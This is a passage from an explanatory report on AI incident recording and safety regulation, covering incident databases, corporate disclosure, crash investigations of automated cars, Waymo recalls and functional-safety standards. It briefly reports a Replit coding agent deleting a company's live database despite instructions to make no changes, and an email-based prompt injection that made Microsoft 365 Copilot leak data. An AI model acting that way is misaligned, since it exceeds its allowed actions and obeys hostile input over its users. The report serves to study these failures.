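If doctors use AI scribes three times as often and the scribes make half as many errors per appointment, recorded errors will rise by 50%, provided the press and the database's editors report and record the same share as before. The database does not count uses, and nobody knows what share of failures it records.

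That share depends partly on what the editors have time to look for. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched back through the local press. As a result, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still worthwhile, because few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have found those cases.

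Incidents can also enter the database late. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated the disaster in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The editors added this as Incident 1546 more than three years later. Atherton's list dates it to 3 February, three days before the earthquake, so anyone studying timing should check the dates against the original reports.

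The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that AI systems are failing less often. The share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

Many of the records concern misuse rather than functionality failures. Atherton sorted the 148 new incidents into ten groups. Four of the groups, covering scams, political influence, sexual images and other misuse of synthetic media, contain 76 incidents. In most of these, the AI apparently did what its user wanted, such as cloning a voice or faking a video. Anyone using the database to study whether products work has to exclude these cases.

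The records are much more useful for identifying kinds of failure, particularly repeated ones, than for estimating failure rates. At least nine of the new incidents involve AI errors in court documents, mostly invented citations or quotations. On 22 March 2026 a delivery robot from Serve Robotics crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later a robot from another company, Coco, crashed into a bus shelter in the same city. A third company could decide from these reports to test its robots on glass shelters, even without knowing the failure rate.

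### One record, thousands of victims

The database counts each incident once, however many people it affects. In July 2026 the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly because its automated moderation had misjudged harmless images. This counts as one incident, as does a single robot hitting a bus shelter. If each victim were counted separately, a few large cases could dominate the database. Michigan's false fraud accusations alone could add about 40,000 entries, 25 times as many as the whole database held in July.

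Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, describe other cases that are hard to record. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no obvious start, because it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It has no obvious end either, since some families lost their children to foster care. Researchers who need a date for every incident will have to choose one more or less arbitrarily.

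Some harms are spread so thinly that no individual victim stands out. For example, a recommendation system that shows slightly more misinformation to millions of people may have a large effect on society. The editors record such cases but find them the hardest to analyse or compare with others.

The editors proposed a category called *variants* for repeated failures of one system. A variant has the same causes as a known incident, causes similar harms and involves the same AI system. With this category, editors would not have to create a full record for every bad translation or invented fact. But they can apply it properly only if they know the cause, and news reports often lack the technical details. Paeth and colleagues had this problem with automated car crashes, because some reports group several crashes without enough information to tell them apart.

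### A registry for agents

A narrower database can have stricter requirements for each record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records about AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source and a supporting quotation, and the researchers leave a field blank if the source doesn't establish the answer.

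They also separate actual harm from harm that someone has only shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to make no changes, which counts as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts only as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything.

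| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to or by a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, but this share mostly reflects how many security researchers publish their findings and is almost no guide to the risk of using an agent. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, the share is 24%, or 31% without the records that came first from a single security website. The share is 54% for fully autonomous agents and 8% for assistants, but that comparison has the same weakness, because few of the assistants' records came from real attacks or accidents, where harm is most common.

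The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests, because that requires only a well-documented list of failures, not a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker triggers the failure, but 92 of the registry's records describe agents that failed without one. A company could sell an agent that passes every InjecAgent test and still deletes a customer's database on its own.

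### What companies tell investors

A public record might embarrass a company into repairing its product or compensating its victims. Two studies from 2026 examined how companies and others responded to incidents, but neither tested whether the public record affected those responses.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether incidents in the database appear in companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

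| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Two of the four incidents that companies specifically identified had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The general language in the other filings matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the rest.

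An investor therefore can't use these filings to find out how often a company's AI fails. But the result is weak evidence that companies hid anything they had to disclose. US securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A chatbot error that seriously harms someone may not affect Alphabet's profits, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The study also left out press releases, earnings calls and company websites, where some of the incidents may have appeared.

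The count of four is fairly robust. A second researcher disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the "lawsuit or investigation" row, and a later review moved one of them up, raising the count to five. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found no disclosures missed by their search. Because the sample was small, the search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7%, or roughly 20 incidents. Even then, more than 90% of the incidents would have had neither a specific mention nor a related legal disclosure.

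### How organisations respond

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked for responses to incidents in news coverage, using one article for each of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. A language model extracted any actions that followed each incident and sorted them by type. It found no response in 2,803 entries, or 29%. The table covers the 6,893 entries that the model classified, and each range gives the lowest and highest figures among the three repositories. An entry can appear in several rows.

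| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 34% to 45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30% to 43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20% to 25% |
| Compensation, or another financial or market measure | 13% to 16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3% to 4% |

The 29% includes articles that didn't describe an AI incident, because the model gave them that label too, so it isn't the share of failures that organisations ignored. This probably explains why the figure was 35% for the OECD monitor, which includes many warnings and hazards, but only 5% for the AI Incident Database. The denial figure is probably too low, because news outlets rarely report on a company that says nothing.

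Because the study uses a single article for each entry, it also misses anything that happened after that article was published. A 2015 article about Michigan's fraud detector could not have mentioned the settlement a judge approved in 2024. On the other hand, the study counts promises as responses without checking whether anyone kept them. The news site CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, after correcting more than half of those it had published. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

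The method can't show that recording an incident leads to a remedy, because the responses come from the same news articles that the repositories use as sources. Most of the responses must have happened, or at least been promised, before anyone created the record. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline refused to pay it. He brought a claim, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, and the repositories recorded the result.

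McGregor built the database mainly to prevent failures, not to compensate victims. Neither study could have detected that benefit, because a prevented failure leaves no incident to report. For example, an engineer might read about the bus shelters and fix a robot before it hits one.

### Proposals for a national database

Companies know about many failures that never reach the press, but they seldom share them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability. A victim's lawyers would want to use an honest written account of how a product hurt someone as evidence in court, so companies have a reason not to write one. McGregor concedes that after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own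 incident records as hoped.

McGregor proposes a "blameless" culture like aviation's, in which people report mistakes because they expect the reports to be used for learning rather than punishment. This would help engineers, but if it kept the reports out of court, it could hurt people like Erin Ralph, who sought Acclarent's internal records. A reporting system could protect people who volunteer information and still let courts obtain the underlying logs and test results.

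Several American groups want the government to run an AI incident database. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national database where companies could report incidents. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a reporting hub established by law. It says that the existing databases could disappear if the organisations behind them withdrew support, and that the OECD's lacks a proper taxonomy.

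In June 2026, members of both parties introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. NIST would also develop common definitions and a national database. An amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) would allow NIST to adapt an existing database instead of building one, or to let an outside organisation maintain it.

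Collecting flaws instead of harms may make companies more willing to take part, because they can report a weakness before it has hurt anyone. McGregor favours starting with security flaws, which companies and governments have long experience of sharing. This approach would suit the email attack on Copilot better than the error in Green's medical record, which involved no attacker.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries and considers voluntary reporting channels and thresholds above which reporting is compulsory. A voluntary channel can collect near misses that no law requires anyone to report, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure and choosing to report it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, did not check its computer's accusations, so it would not have known there were failures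 to report.

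## Automated cars: compulsory crash reports, investigators and recalls

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The AI Incident Database depends on what journalists can discover about a failure, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, spent 20 months investigating this crash. It obtained the car's recorded data, video from inside and outside the car, the operator's phone records and details of how Uber ran its tests.

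### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict where the object would go. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path as the car approached at about 44 mph.

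| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
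| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, although she was walking steadily across the road. When it kept one label long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

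Uber also had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operator training covered jaywalkers.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

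Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, more than the 0.71 g Uber's software allowed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 20 mph, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Early coverage, such as KQED's, was partly right to attribute the car's failure to slow down to the disabled braking. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a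 company that knew only about the disabled braking might have switched it back on without fixing the labelling fault.

### The operator and the company

A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but the tablet's records showed no such activity, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

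The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The board also asked why Uber had relied on one person's attention, which a police inquiry could reasonably have left out. People are bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. It had cameras pointing at the remaining operator but seldom checked the video, even after catching 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

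Uber corrected many of these faults before the board published its report. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away. Volvo's braking system stayed on, and the software kept an object's history when it changed the object's label. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

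### Advice without force

The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it cannot fine a company or order a recall. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that voluntary publication was the quickest way forward.

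NHTSA had a point about performance, because there was no accepted test for self-driving systems. But officials don't need such a test to ask who checks that operators are watching the road, or what the car does when it can no longer avoid a crash. Asking either question could have revealed a serious weakness in Uber's plans.

The board's lack of power may help it get information. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from its conclusions. Claimants can still use the investigators' separate factual reports. McGregor wants a similar arrangement for AI incidents, though investigations like the one in Tempe would be expensive to carry out for every incident in his database.

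### What companies must report

In June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named companies that make vehicles or equipment with the relevant technology and to operators of self-driving fleets.

The order distinguishes two kinds of technology. A *Level 2* system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The reporting deadlines depend on the kind of system and the severity of the crash.

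| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |

Some crashes with less damage also go into the monthly reports, for example if no other vehicle was involved.

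A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this rule, a company could leave out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. In Tempe, Uber's software disengaged when the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The deadline starts when the company first hears of the crash, even if it hears from a news story or a lawsuit and has not checked the facts. A company that files a late, incomplete or false report can be fined $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

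The 2025 amendment relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one, and no longer have to send an update after ten days. NHTSA also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring Level 2 reports for crashes in which the only trigger was a tow. The extra four days probably make little difference to a defect investigation that takes months. Losing those Level 2 reports matters more, because a car that needs towing may have crashed at high speed without hurting anyone.

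The public also can't see everything NHTSA receives. A company may ask the agency to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need these details most to work out the cause.

The order lasts until 2028. In 2026, after a consultation that drew 14 comments, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for collecting the reports for another three years. The agency had earlier announced that it planned to make the order a permanent regulation, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

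NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But by July the Trump administration was developing requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports.

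### Crashes per mile

The order makes companies report crashes but not the total miles their fleets drive, so its counts have the same weakness as the FDA's reports about TruDi. A company with 60 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.2 per million, has a lower crash rate than one with six in one million miles.

Crash counts can mislead even after they are adjusted for mileage. Some cars automatically send crash data to their makers and others don't, so a maker with better data may report more crashes. Companies have also filed reports under the wrong kind of system, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. Comparisons with human drivers are also biased, because self-driving companies report minor collisions that ordinary drivers might never report to the police.

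Kusano and colleagues (2025) dealt with several of these problems in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. The researchers took crash data from the reports Waymo files under the order and mileage from the company itself. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

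In 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had an estimated 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim of "twelve times fewer" injury crashes with pedestrians, which is a reduction of about 92%.

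Waymo employees wrote the study, but the crash reports are public and falsifying them is illegal. The rates for human drivers are less certain because researchers have to estimate how many injuries never reach police records, but modest errors in those rates could not explain a 96% reduction. The study predates Waymo's freeway rides for the public and covers too few miles to compare deaths.

### Cruise leaves out the dragging

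On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for self-driving cars, said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to play the video rather than describe what happened, but connection problems interfered with playback. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, yet nobody at the meeting pointed it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial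 attitude to regulators more than a deliberate plan to deceive.

The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The omission concealed the most important fact about the software, because any car might have hit someone thrown in front of it, but a careful human driver would not have moved off with a person underneath.

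In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a collision. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities commission collected another $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, less than 1% of the restructuring costs that General Motors reported for Cruise. The suspension hurt the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

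Compulsory reporting worked badly here because the company decided what to include. The regulators caught the omission because more than one agency had information about the crash and the car had recorded video. NHTSA could rely less on a company's account by requiring the video and sensor data with every report of a serious injury.

### Repairing a fleet with software

A vehicle recall in the United States begins when a maker reports a safety defect to NHTSA, either on its own initiative or under pressure. The maker must then offer a free remedy. Owners of ordinary cars may ignore a recall notice for years, but Waymo controls its whole fleet and can update every car remotely, although a faulty update could also reach every car.

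The table lists six of its recalls. The November 2026 figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was on tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |
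| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

The first three recalls followed crashes, but the later ones mainly concerned dangerous driving that had not yet hurt anyone. The Standing General Order does not require reports of such near misses, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. NHTSA had to learn about them from other sources, including school-bus cameras.

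### Did the school-bus repair work?

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do so. Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, before it filed the recall on 10 December.

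The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo car and was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses picked up and dropped off children. It also reported five more violations in November that it said happened after Waymo updated its software.

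Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. That may be true, but checking it would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how many they passed.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus while three other vehicles drove past. The car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. In total, six vehicles passed the bus. A software update that made cars stop more reliably would not have prevented this, because the car did stop. Waymo also needed to correct whatever led the worker to give the wrong answer, such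 as poor video, inadequate training or too little time.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the violations the agency had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

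The repair therefore did not solve the problem, at least at first. It may still have reduced the rate of violations, since Waymo's fleet was growing and the period after the repair may have been longer than the one before it. NHTSA has not published the total number of violations. The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and police don't issue a citation for every violation. NHTSA should find out in its review how many of the later cases came from the original fault, from a new one or from mistakes by remote workers.

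### Closed freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026, days before the company filed its two recalls. The department said that three robotaxis had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

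Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes. According to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, the company had counted 11 entries into those lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways while it developed a final repair. That restriction is a sensible temporary remedy because it removes the danger before anyone fully understands the fault. Waymo could have protected children in Austin in much the same way by stopping its service during school-bus hours, as the district had asked.

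Waymo had recalled thousands of robotaxis earlier in 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A repair can work in the situations engineers have seen but fail in slightly different ones. A regulator could therefore ask for test results from road closures that the engineers had not used to develop the repair.

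### The verdict against Tesla

Recalls repair vehicles but do not compensate people already hurt. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

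McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he admitted he had not been watching the road. He settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had failed to make sure they paid attention, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

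The claimants also had trouble obtaining the car's data. Tesla said it could not find a set of recordings from the crash, but the claimants' expert recovered the data from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent it to Tesla soon after the collision. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not deliberately hidden anything.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The jury divided the blame between a careless driver and a product that made carelessness more dangerous, much as the NTSB had divided it between Uber and its operator.

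In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla could still pursue the appeal it had promised after the verdict.

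## A pedestrian detector for emergency braking: applying functional-safety standards

Crash investigations and recalls start from a failure that has already happened. Engineers in industries such as chemicals, railways and car making also follow *functional safety* standards, which require them to work out beforehand how a system could hurt people and how rare that harm must be. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system doing its job. For example, a light beam that stops a saw when a hand crosses it has to work at the right moment, whereas a steel cage around the saw protects people just by being there.

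An automatic emergency brake is a protective system too. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete *safety case* for one called SMIRK, whose software learned to recognise pedestrians from examples. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases for products that use machine learning are seldom public, but anyone can check SMIRK's.

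### Grades for protective systems

The parent standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic protective systems in any industry. It begins with *hazard analysis*, in which engineers list how a machine could hurt people, how badly and how often. For the saw, they then specify a *safety function*, which is to stop the blade within a tenth of a second when something breaks the light beam. The *safe state* is the condition this function brings about, here a stationary blade.

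Suppose a hand strays towards the blade once a year, and the company will tolerate one serious injury in 5,000 years of operation. The beam may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands (0.02%). IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four *safety integrity levels*.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in constant or frequent use | Average time between failures at the upper limit | Failures per demand, if needed at most once a year |
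|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The saw needs level 3. To show that the beam meets that level, the engineers have to deal with two kinds of fault. *Random* faults occur when parts wear out or break. Manufacturers have sold many identical relays and chips, so they know roughly how often these fail. Engineers can then add up the failure rates and compare the total with the table.

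*Systematic* faults are mistakes in the specification, the design or the software. They are present from the start and cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Redundancy protects against a worn-out relay but not against a faulty program, because every copy has the same fault. Nobody can look up a rate for such mistakes, so IEC 61508 instead prescribes reviews, coding rules, tests and independent assessors, with stricter demands at higher levels. These practices make mistakes rarer, but they don't prove that a program will fail less than once in ten million hours.

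A trained neural network's errors are systematic in this sense, since the same image produces the same wrong answer every time. But reviewers can't find the mistake by reading the code, because no line of it describes what a pedestrian looks like. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little guidance on AI beyond recommending against using it to correct faults at level 2 and above.

### Standards for cars and for AI

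ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in situations where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. A hazard with the worst rating on all three gets the top grade, ASIL D (automotive safety integrity level D). Each step down on any rating lowers the grade by one, through C, B and A to ordinary quality control.

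*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) puts braking and steering at grade D and the software that interprets the car's surroundings at grade B. A maker can also split a demanding requirement between independent parts, each built to a lower grade, as *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) explains.

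BMW had to satisfy ISO 26262 for its first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW made its case and where the standard fell short. ISO 26262 covers departures from a specification, so if the specification doesn't mention potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned under the standard. The standard also calls for engineers to correct every error they find, but any detector will still miss some pedestrians however much they improve it.

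ISO 21448, published in 2022, is about the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that occurs without any fault, when every part works as designed, as Uber's software largely did in Tempe, but the design is inadequate. Engineers look for conditions that could make the system dangerous, such as low sun, then test the ones they know about and estimate the risk from those they don't. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and start again.

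In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while the ordinary software around it stays under the older ISO 26262. If the model can't meet a requirement, engineers can change the system around it, for example by adding a different kind of sensor or restricting where the car may use the model.

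Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned an acceptable risk for the whole car into a target for the model. Deriving that target is the hard part for a self-driving car. ISO received a proposal for a full series of standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, in March 2026.

Outside the car industry, the main guidance is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It distinguishes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

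Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements in Part 1, which engineers will use together with existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. BSI, the British standards body, reports that the international committees for AI and for functional safety are drafting it together. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

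### What SMIRK has to do

Researchers and engineers from several Swedish organisations built SMIRK in a two-year project. They combined ISO 21448, then still a draft, with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and produces 34 pieces of evidence.

SMIRK is a program that brakes a simulated car. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

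The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for no reason, which the engineers call *ghost braking*. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to cause a death, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot prevent it. Ghost braking could therefore deserve the stricter safety grade under ISO 26262. This helps explain why makers of emergency braking systems accept some missed pedestrians to avoid ghost braking.

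Borg and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by limiting SMIRK to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Within those conditions, it has to meet numerical limits on missed pedestrians and false detections.

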